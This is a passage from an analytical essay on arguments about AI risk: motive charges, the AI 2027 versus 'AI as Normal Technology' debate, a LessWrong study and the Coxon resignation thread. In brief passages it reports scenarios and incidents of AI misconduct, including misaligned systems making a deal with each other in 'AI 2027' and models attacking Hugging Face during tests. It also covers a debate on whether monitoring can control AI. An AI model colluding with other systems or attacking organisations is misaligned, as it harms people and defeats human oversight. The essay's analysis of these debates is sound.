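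A third charge is ideological zeal. Much of the AI safety community overlaps with the Rationalists, a group interested in the study of reasoning that gathered around LessWrong. Karpf writes that "Rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood" and calls it essentially a cult, crediting Cal Newport with the point. In *Some of All Fears* (2026), the commentator Andrew Sharp describes the leaders of AI companies as "zealous ideologues with high IQs" and little experience of life outside their industry. Both writers accept that the people they criticise are sincere.

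Finally, some critics say that money from wealthy donors is behind the alarm. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reported that Sacks attributes it to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the election season and to competition from open-source AI. A donor who funds people who already hold a belief has not caused that belief, though the money may explain why the public hears from them so often.

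Critics sometimes combine charges that are hard to reconcile. Someone who exaggerates a danger to sell software does not fully believe in it, whereas a cult member does. Sacks told CBS News for its report *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic." A panic and a psyop can exist together only if some people spread fear deliberately and others sincerely come to feel it, so a critic who alleges both should say who belongs in which group.

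### Charges against those who dismiss

Alexander makes a motive argument himself when he remarks in parentheses that LeCun, the only one of the three Turing Award winners who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, which could lose value under strict rules. Tyler Johnston argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the attacks on safety advocates and have "less-than-pure motivations" of their own. He concedes that many well-funded groups also promote warnings about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

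A harsher accusation compares AI companies with tobacco and oil companies, which publicly disputed their own researchers' evidence of harm. The accusation requires proof that a company knows of a danger and denies it. This does not describe Anthropic well, since it publicises the danger and continues to build. In 2023, Alexander made a comparison that fits better, likening an OpenAI statement about safety to one that ExxonMobil might issue about the climate. Akash (2023) started a discussion of his post on a forum for effective altruists, where Geoffrey Miller argued that companies which do not take the risk seriously are the real existential risk. On this view, a company that warns of the danger and continues to build deserves as much criticism as one that denies it.

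Another charge is inconsistency. According to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Alexander argues that opponents of safety rules say the rules would help China, yet support selling it AI chips. He estimates that safety rules would add at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model, while chip exports could cut the American advantage in computing power from thirtyfold to 1.7-fold. If someone holds both positions, fear of China is probably not their main reason for opposing the rules. But this argument applies only to named people who hold both positions, and the rules could still help China even if the person who says so has another reason for opposing them.

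### Alexander's case against the corporate plot

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Alexander tried to refute the stories about hype, distraction and capture, calling them all "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

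For independent experts, he points to the AI Impacts survey, most of whose respondents were academics, and to Hinton, Bengio and several people who left the industry. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Kokotajlo now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

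This is good evidence that the fear did not start as company marketing. It does not quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander gives only the survey's overall result, without comparing academics with company staff. The people he cites are also less separate than his list suggests. He counts Paul Christiano among the independent voices, but later in the essay he quotes a 2017 podcast interview in which Amodei said that OpenAI's safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano. The essay *What just happened?*, written from inside the AI safety community, complains that the community hardly criticised AI companies until recently. People who are not paid by a company can still belong to its social circle. However, this objection hardly applies to Bengio or to the hundreds of academics who answered the survey.

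The evidence about dates is strongest for Amodei. In 2013, when he did not work in technology, he was discussing the possibility that a superintelligence would destroy humanity. In the 2017 interview he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate. He hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley told OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. He recalled that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

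Amodei therefore held the fear, and a version of the proposed remedy, years before Anthropic existed, so he cannot have invented them to protect it. But a person can acquire a belief honestly and later find it useful, and the early record does not show whether the details of a 2026 bill suit his company. Elon Musk likewise called AI an existential threat in 2014, and Altman gave a similar warning in early 2015, before they helped to found OpenAI that December. Karpf accepts that Amodei believes what he says, but does not extend this to Altman or Musk despite their early warnings.

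Events have mostly supported Alexander's view that the plot would be a poor one. TechCrunch's report pointed out that a sophisticated strategy would probably not make an enemy of the federal government. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI company leaders as a "monumental political liability" in the capital. Trump called the fears a hoax, and VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. A company that only wanted to boost sales could also praise its product without warning that it might kill its customers.

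Still, people do attempt foolish plans, and the failure of a strategy does not prove that nobody had it. A company could also profit from warnings even if no politician listened. Amodei writes in his November essay that many recruits chose Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice, and that they said so to the companies they turned down. He adds that customers sometimes respond in a similar way. He presents this as a "Race to the Top", in which competition spreads good behaviour, but it also means that a reputation for caution helps Anthropic hire and sell.

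Alexander has a different kind of stake. His *Against SURA* (2026) argues against the view that safety-minded companies must stop on their own. If no global pause is possible, he wants these companies to be far enough ahead to use their lead for alignment research before releasing a superintelligence. Readers who know this may expect him to be generous to Anthropic, but it does not change the fact that the debate took place in 2013.

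He rebuts the claim that executives invented the danger, but he does not answer Karpf, who agrees that "this isn't just marketing hype" and adds that "just because they believe it doesn't mean we should believe them". Karpf argues that the insiders have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. That explanation also needs evidence, since people can come to agree because they have seen the same facts. It also does not account for Hinton and Bengio, whose knowledge of neural networks did not come from a Rationalist forum.

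### How a sincere company can want convenient rules

Honest belief and self-interest can also lead people to support the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because bans on Sunday alcohol sales served both Baptists who wanted less drinking and bootleggers who wanted less competition. Both motives can exist within an AI company, and sometimes within one person. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026), former Anthropic employee Ivan Vendrov recalls a "fear-greed complex" that paralysed him at the company and that he now sees everywhere around San Francisco.

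In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but calls his September plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic". Amodei proposed placing evaluators from an outside body, such as the nonprofit METR, inside each company, and compared them with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors have power because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's staff earn, he expects many of them to apply for jobs there. He compares them with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

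These are good objections because they would hold even if Amodei's motives were entirely good. His November plan would address one of them by making the evaluators compulsory by law, but a law alone would not stop them from hoping for a job.

The same test applies to Sacks's objection about fixed costs. To use invented numbers, if the required audits cost $20 million per model, they would add 0.2% to the cost of a $10 billion model and 20% to the cost of a $100 million model. Whether this protects the large company from smaller rivals depends on which models the law covers. In October 2026 Sacks criticised a bill drafted by Anthropic that treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited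 to true frontier companies". A fixed threshold covers more firms, including smaller ones, as computing gets cheaper. Legislators could raise it over time, although VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and modify.

The same bill displeased Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears extinction from AI and often praises Anthropic, for the opposite reason. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) called the draft "not clearly superior to passing nothing", given how many state laws it would override. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft only put the company's published ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company wanted in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz answered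 that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would accept. One can note that replacing many state rules with a single federal one would be convenient for any large developer without doubting that the bill's drafters are afraid of AI.

According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks has also proposed a test of the companies' sincerity, telling them to slow down without asking for anything in return. He reportedly prefers liability for damage to a system of government approvals. A company could fail Sacks's test and still be sincere. A factory owner, for example, can sincerely want a law that makes every factory filter its smoke and still refuse to be the only one who pays for filters. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival and leave the world no safer.

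Anyone can use this excuse, as Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He compares Alexander's plan with the openly nationalistic plans of some technology entrepreneurs. Although Alexander's sounds wise and theirs sound domineering, Buterin thinks they "amount to basically the exact same thing", because in both the self-declared good people build dangerous AI first. For someone deciding whether to allow this, the builders' motives matter less than their conduct.

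### When a motive bears on a claim

A speaker's motives matter most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model, so when an employee says it is dangerous, they have reason to ask what might have led the employee to say so. Motives matter less when listeners can check the argument themselves. Sharp calls the leaders of AI companies zealots, but that is not evidence about whether a rogue AI could wipe out the banking system's records. He also says that most large financial institutions keep backups disconnected from any network, and readers can check whether that is true and whether the backups would be enough.

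For testimony, the useful question is how much likelier the speaker would be to say this if it were true than if it were false. If p is the listener's estimate of the danger before hearing the statement, and k is how many times likelier the statement is if the danger is real, then:

estimate afterwards = pk/(pk + 1 − p)

A listener might start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If the speaker would be 1.5 times as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing the warning raises the listener's estimate to 14%. If the speaker would be five times as likely, the estimate rises to 36%. The table applies this calculation to different speakers. All its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

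| Speaker and statement | Chance of the statement if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Listener's estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive whose company gains from warnings, warns | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| Employee who gives up equity to speak, warns | 5% | 1% | 36% |
| Investor in AI companies, dismisses | 60% | 90% | 7% |
| Investor in AI companies, warns | 40% | 10% | 31% |

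An executive's warning tells listeners little if the executive would probably have given it whether or not the danger was real. The hype charge is valid to that extent, and it justifies giving the warning less weight. But the warning would be evidence of safety only if executives were more likely to warn when there was no danger.

Sacrifices can make an executive's statements more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and VandeHei and Allen report that it delayed the initial training of its next model by six weeks. Karpf, however, writes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #193*, quotes an amended version of the company's filing for that share sale, which warned that Anthropic might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress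 due to AI. A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, so this warning deserves more weight than an essay. But lawyers put every risk they can think of into such filings, and some investors will read faster progress as good news.

Employees' warnings are more persuasive when they give up money, because someone only pretending to be worried would be less likely to do so. Kokotajlo risked his equity. In Axios's *Scoop*, Jacob Coxon describes leaving Anthropic two months before any equity vested, while still holding equity in OpenAI. Karpf replies that Coxon will soon find another well-paid job in AI safety, which would make the sacrifice smaller.

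But even a large sacrifice shows only that the speaker is sincere. The calculation depends on k, how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not, and a sincere person may give the same warning in both cases. If Karpf is right that insiders absorbed their fear from their community, and would feel it whatever the models did, then k is close to 1 and the estimate stays near 10%. If they became afraid because of what they saw in the models, k is higher. A listener should therefore ask a former employee what they observed, and whether it changed their mind, before asking how much money they lost.

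The strength of this evidence also depends on how many people could have resigned. By the table's figures, a company with 1,000 employees would produce about 50 such resignations if the danger were real and about ten if it were not. At least one is almost certain in both cases, so news that somebody has resigned should hardly change the estimate. News that 50 people had resigned would be much stronger evidence, provided they had not simply persuaded each other.

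In the investor's two rows, the same interest can weaken one statement and strengthen another. A person who profits from fast development will probably call the danger exaggerated whether or not it is, so the dismissal lowers the estimate only from 10% to 7%. If the same person warns of the danger, against their own interest, the estimate rises to 31%. Alexander's test for Amodei should apply to LeCun too. LeCun publicly dismissed fears of a machine takeover years before he founded his company, so the company did not create his opinion, although he already worked for Facebook at the time.

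### Labels that do the sorting

People can make an argument about motive with a one-word label. Someone who calls a speaker a "shill" alleges that the speaker was paid for an opinion, without having to say who paid or how much. "Doomer" suggests a gloomy temperament or membership of a movement. Once listeners know which label applies, they can predict the speaker's conclusion and stop listening before they hear the reasons. Karpf, for example, writes that readers who think of Amodei as "the good AI guy" find responsible leadership in his essay, while those who think of him as a huckster find "more hucksterdom".

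Labels also merge people who disagree. "Doomer" can cover both a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance and wants more testing and Kokotajlo, with his estimate of 80%. "Shill" can cover a paid lobbyist, an investor who would hold the same view without the investment, and an academic with no money in AI. Critics can then refute the weakest member of the group and treat everyone else as refuted. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *the failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* objected that talking about a single doomer movement was one of several rhetorical moves that made it easy for the author to stay on a "high horse".

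The essay's reason for using the name is that most members of the movement first called themselves advocates of "AI safety", but groups with smaller concerns than extinction soon adopted the phrase. People who fear extinction do need a name that distinguishes them from people with concerns such as chatbot politeness. The psychologist Steven Pinker similarly separates "AI safety" from "AI doom" in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), a reply to Alexander. The distinction is useful if it identifies which claims Pinker accepts, but it can also put reasonable proposals under "AI safety" and unwelcome people under "AI doom".

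Mockery can contain an argument too. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), Faine Greenwood imagines a country that ignores its aviation experts and pays bloggers "with creative facial hair" to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and attack people with drones. Greenwood's serious complaint is that people without experience of regulation are getting the money and attention that experienced regulators need. A reader could check that by looking at who advises governments and what they have regulated before. The joke makes it harder to notice that the comparison assumes the point in dispute, which is whether the danger from AI is as far-fetched as the danger from dogs. Companies are spending billions of dollars to develop AI, and the imagined dogs have no equivalent.

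## How arguments develop between blogs

Much of the argument about AI risk takes place on blogs, including the exchange in which Alexander accused Cowen of the safe uncertainty fallacy. Swoboda and colleagues found that critics had made their objections to existential risk mostly in popular media and seldom in scholarly form. Many of the best-known objections are therefore missing from journals, and readers who look for them on blogs have to allow for how an argument changes as one writer after another takes it up.

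### From a post to a newspaper

A post can begin as a private conversation. Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, had a long debate with the futurist Ramez Naam about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build even better ones. Smith persuaded Naam to write up the sceptical case and published it as *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). This gave Smith's readers a worked-out argument, but most of the back-and-forth was lost because Naam was the post's only author.

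Critics often reply in their own posts, with titles that contradict the original. These rebuttals add counterarguments but tend to obscure where the two sides agree. For example, *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct, although its title doesn't suggest this.

Comments can add knowledge that neither side has. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that AI need not take decades to learn to drive, because teenagers learn in months by getting more out of each example. A commenter who had taught adults to ride motorcycles replied that learners corner correctly by steering in a counterintuitive way that nobody teaches them. They may be reusing evolved abilities that an AI would lack. The commenter agreed with the post's conclusion and objected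 only to the comparison with teenagers, but the objection improves the argument only if later writers read the comments.

Roundups bring a post to people who would not have found it. In February 2026 the weekly digest *Monday AI Radar 12* made an essay by Dean Ball on recursive self-improvement its top pick. It began its short summary with the claim that "the intelligence explosion has begun", so readers in a hurry get the conclusion without the reasons. In June 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Narayanan and Kapoor and added his own experience. They had written that software work is slowed by deciding what to build, by checking and answering for the result, and by the deep understanding that both require. Willison reported that AI already helped with deciding and checking, but that understanding was still the key to his own value.

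On podcasts, speakers can ask at once what the other person means. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they had held eight to ten moderated conversations in a year and found them more productive than written rebuttals. They said people feel freer to ask stupid questions because someone edits the recording before release. In one of these discussions, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, conceded that his 2021 forecast had been much better about the technology than about its social effects. But listeners cannot check a spoken claim as easily as a written one with links.

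Columnists often reduce the dispute to a single question. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, summarised Narayanan and Kapoor's position fairly but placed it under the question "Is artificial intelligence normal?" In January 2026, AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* of "substantial errors" in several news articles, including one in The Guardian headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said the group had expected a breakthrough that would "likely occur by 2027", but also reported Kokotajlo's statement that 2027 had never been a certainty.

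### Conventions of argument

Bloggers often quote long passages before answering them so that readers can check whether the answer is fair, but even an accurate quotation can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. The AI Futures Project quoted the prediction and replied that evolution on the African savannah had not selected for accurate forecasts, so human ability was unlikely to be the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that their essay had a section arguing that biology does not fix human ability, because people extend it with tools. The objection is fair, but it does not show that today's teams are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor base that view on the claim that extra computation helps less in forecasting than in chess, but they do not test this claim.

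Many bloggers also try to restate an opponent's best case, as Alexander did when he offered three readings of Cowen. This is harder when the opponent has left something out. The AI Futures Project could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to say when AI might transform the world, so it used an analogy in their essay to guess 50 to 100 years. It clearly labelled the number as a guess, but a reader who skims could easily remember it as Narayanan and Kapoor's own estimate.

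Naming a fallacy makes it easier to recognise elsewhere, but also lets people accuse a writer of it without showing where the writer committed it. Naming a position has similar drawbacks. Narayanan complained in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that people hear the word "normal" and assume they know what it means. He and Kapoor have said that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but would not have set their view apart from talk of superintelligence. The education writer Audrey Watters, who belongs to neither camp, objects to the word itself in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026).

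If a forecast states a probability, rather than using a phrase such as Cowen's "distant possibility", readers can later see how wrong it was. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with strong records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025.

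Betting goes further, because the two sides must agree on an event, a deadline and a judge, and the loser pays. Bets can settle disputes about test scores or company revenue, though not about extinction. A survey can also record predictions to check later, without money at stake. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion for the rest of the year.

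### Blogs and journals compared

Blogs are much faster than journals. By the day after Anthropic employees warned of extinction in September 2026, Newport had published an essay on the subject and a follow-up, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He wrote the follow-up because he feared that his conclusions "might have been hard to follow". Bareis and colleagues, by contrast, searched for papers in September 2024 and published their review in 2026. But speed can make arguments less careful. Newport first presented doubts about superintelligence as a belief that many computer scientists share, then wrote flatly in the follow-up that Anthropic and OpenAI "are not able to create superintelligent AI". A journal's referees would probably have questioned the change.

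Bloggers can also correct themselves quickly. A 2022 LessWrong post, *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, sorted about twenty bloggers by their views. It listed the blogger behind Nintil as a sceptic for having endorsed someone else's argument. The blogger replied in the comments that the endorsement had been too strong, and amended the original post. Few journals could make a correction in days, but no editor could have required this one, and it happened only because somebody quoted the old post.

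Journal editors and referees influence which subjects academics write about, while bloggers choose their own with their readers in mind. The 2022 post found that 28 of Holden Karnofsky's 88 posts on one blog were mainly about AI risk, more than ten times the rate of anyone else on the list. Others who agreed the danger was serious had written one or two posts about it among hundreds. The post's author suspected they found the subject unusually hard, felt unqualified, or worried about presenting the arguments badly. One blogger partly confirmed this in the comments, saying he had nothing particularly smart to add. A shortage of posts is therefore weak evidence that bloggers are unconcerned.

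### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a forecast in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". OpenAI hired him a year later, as Alexander recalls in *Introducing AI 2027*. After leaving the company, Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel. In April 2025 he and Lifland, with colleagues including Alexander, published "AI 2027", a detailed story about the next few years. In the story, AI systems take over AI research inside a leading company and soon far surpass people. In the worst version, the United States and China use misaligned AI systems against each other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. The team called itself "highly uncertain" and offered the story as a way to prepare.

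The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* the same month. They argue that a long chain of steps separates a new ability in a laboratory from its effects on society. Companies have to turn models into products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt, all of which takes time. Because benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, they argue, society has many opportunities to intervene even if the laboratories move fast.

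The two teams interpreted the evidence on the speed of adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis missed two-thirds of cases, which helps explain why institutions are cautious. The AI Futures Project replied that the least cautious users determine how fast adoption happens. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals.

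Both can be right, because a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. However, the story in "AI 2027" depends on AI companies, governments and armed forces, and hospitals and casual users matter little to it. AI companies already use their own latest models.

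The teams also disagreed about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep AI under control with audits, monitoring and limited permissions, even without solving alignment. The AI Futures Project compared this with computer security, where good passwords stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. The comparison works only if AI becomes as capable as the agency in the example, which was the point in dispute.

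In their September 2025 reply, Narayanan and Kapoor said the rebuttal "mostly talks past us". Alexander had treated recursive self-improvement, which they had hardly discussed, as the central disagreement. They argued that an AI system cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. They also admitted that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement happened.

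Members of both teams had attended a workshop in July 2025 where participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher who was also there, wrote the first draft of a joint statement, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied. It appeared in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) and lists eleven points of agreement.

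The "AI 2027" team conceded that AI would be a normal technology, spreading gradually and serving mostly as a tool, until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They thought it more likely than not, "though only barely", that strong AGI would not arrive before 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if it did arrive within a decade, their framework would have failed or stopped being useful. They agreed that alignment is unsolved and that a secret, rapid improvement in AI could be catastrophic. Both teams supported independent audits and better protection for whistleblowers. The table shows their remaining disagreements.

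| Question | Authors of "AI 2027" | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Can a company develop strong AGI in the laboratory? | Yes, probably within a decade | No, it needs slow feedback from the real world |
| What happens if AI automates AI research? | Progress accelerates dramatically | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, may hold it back |
| Do high test scores mean that AI can replace workers? | Some tests are important evidence | No, people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years |
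| Can people control AI without alignment? | Only the weaker systems | Other controls will help to manage its effects |

Rivals can agree on a forecast and still be wrong. Both teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, which proved too cautious, at least in mathematics. Williams notes that by November 2026 AI had produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, and a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

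### Revisions in 2026

When "AI 2027" appeared, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028, and Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were both 2031. By November 2025 their medians had moved to 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

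In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead made their dates slightly earlier and added a new method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They start with how much AI speeds up programmers at leading AI companies. If u is the speed-up today, A the speed-up that an automated coder would provide, and d the number of months in which u − 1 doubles, then:

months remaining = d × log₂((A − 1)/(u − 1))

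Kokotajlo's estimates are u = 2, A = 20 and d = 5, which give about 21 months, or roughly May 2028. The result depends heavily on u, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, which would give 44 months. The team now also states that its dates assume only technical limits slow development, so a delay caused by a government pause would not make the forecast wrong.

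The team also graded its scenario and found that events had moved at about 70–90% of the predicted speed. It admitted that China had not brought its AI projects together by mid-2026, as the scenario had predicted it would, and that it had overestimated how much the public would be thinking about AI. Few pundits publish their mistakes like this, but the team chose the measures itself, and it acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased when choosing the numbers for its forecasts.

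Narayanan and Kapoor have become firmer about jobs and less firm about self-improvement. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) describes office work as a sandwich whose layers are deciding what to do, doing it and delivering the result. They argue that AI shrinks only the middle layer and that better models alone will not remove the other two. In 2025 they wrote that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026 Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that it holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He still denied that any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work, but this narrower claim moves him closer to the "AI 2027" authors on what they had called the main disagreement.

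### How LessWrong changed after ChatGPT

One exchange between well-known writers may not be typical of a whole community. Researchers studied LessWrong more systematically, using 884 posts about AI risk and alignment from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They first read a small sample closely and found two kinds of discussion. Posts about "abstract" risk reasoned philosophically about future systems that escape control, while posts about "tangible" risk used evidence about existing systems, such as how cheaply someone could strip a model of its safety training.

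The researchers then wrote 32 typical sentences for each kind and used a language model to measure how closely every post resembled them. They assigned each post to the kind with the higher score. To check the method, three of the researchers classified 40 posts by hand and settled on an answer for each. The method agreed with 85% of these answers. Before settling on them, any two of the researchers had agreed about 80% of the time.

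The share of LessWrong posts about tangible risk rose from 28.5% before ChatGPT's release to 39.5% afterwards. When the researchers kept only the clearer cases and scored each post on a scale from abstract to tangible, the average moved 0.41 standard deviations towards tangible. The release of GPT-4 in March 2023 coincided with a smaller shift of 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant under a stricter standard. About 60% of posts still leaned towards the site's older, more abstract concerns.

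A before-and-after comparison cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, and GPT-4 came out so soon afterwards that the effects of the two releases are hard to separate. The researchers also report that up to 94% of authors wrote both kinds of post, which they take as evidence that the debate is not split into two hostile camps. That figure is probably too high, because a single misclassified post can make an author appear to write both kinds. The figure fell to 2.3% when the researchers counted only the most clear-cut posts, but few authors had enough of these posts to show whether they wrote both kinds.

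### Who gets heard

Specialised vocabulary discourages newcomers. One post in the LessWrong sample contains a thought experiment about drawing a random plan from the space of all writable plans, weighted by length in a formal language. This wording is precise to readers who know the terms. A commenter on the 2022 post about bloggers had read LessWrong for years but mostly stayed silent, because "it's painful to try to interact here". Moderators review each newcomer's first contribution, and established members' votes count for more. These rules keep out careless posts, but they also favour people who already write like members.

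Money may make writers less willing to change their minds. Williams and Thompson both depend on paying subscribers, who may leave if a writer they pay for reassurance or alarm stops providing it. This incentive is plausible, but writers don't always follow it. Williams, who leans towards scepticism about superintelligence, told readers that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive. Names and titles can tie writers to a position as strongly as income does. Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after their thesis and are writing a book about it, and the AI Futures Project's best-known work has a year in its title. Either team would find it awkward to say it had been wrong from the start.

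A few prolific writers can also come to stand for the whole dispute. Alexander answered Cowen, helped write "AI 2027" and then answered Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project remarked that the public had cast its team as the people who think AI will be fast and Narayanan and Kapoor as the people who think it will be slow, although it regarded its opponents as "maybe 75% allies". Narayanan and Kapoor resist the idea of a scale from slow to fast, because they think the two teams hold different theories of how technology affects society, with no obvious midpoint. Critics such as Watters, who objects to calling AI normal, may not fit on such a scale at all, because that objection is not about how fast AI will arrive.

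## How repetition and social media spread a claim

The bloggers who argued over "AI 2027" took months to answer each other and wrote mostly for people who already followed the subject. In September 2026, seven short posts on X took only two days to draw worldwide attention to the fear that AI may kill everyone. The posts added little to earlier warnings, so new evidence cannot explain why they spread so far.

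### The Coxon thread

Jacob Coxon, 27, had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, he announced his resignation and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In his third post, he wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a claim that Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* called his most powerful pronouncement. He added that this was not a marketing stunt, because many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press.

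The rest of the thread dealt with what to do. Coxon thought American companies had become more likely to agree on a slower pace since AI models attacked the company Hugging Face during tests. But he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. In the last post, he asked researchers at AI companies to call for different conditions.

Like Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, backed Coxon. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Five days after the thread, Dario Amodei told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). A Pentagon official, however, dismissed the warning as a "doom loop" (Constantin,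 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*).

Coxon's colleagues confirmed less than many readers may have assumed. They could say what people at Anthropic believe, but that does not show the belief is right. Hubinger also gave a different period from Coxon. He put the risk above 10% "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, while Coxon wrote about the end of the current decade. This difference is easy to lose when people repeat the claim. For example, paddo's post quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary at the top changes the period to "this decade".

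Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings but reached far fewer people. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". The table combines figures from paddo and from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026).

| Post | Views | Reposts | Time of count |
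|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | – | Not given |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | About 5,000 | After 48 hours |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million | 164,000 | After nearly five days |

Coxon's post passed 150 million views within two days, according to a Bloomberg figure that Constantin cites. The 24.1 million views shown in Zeteo's reproduction of the post were probably an earlier count.

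Sharma's post had about five reposts per thousand views, and Coxon's had about one. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different periods, but it suggests that the typical viewer of Coxon's post was not especially eager to repost it. A post that reaches people with no particular interest in AI is usually reposted at a lower rate, even while its total number of reposts grows.

### Why this warning spread

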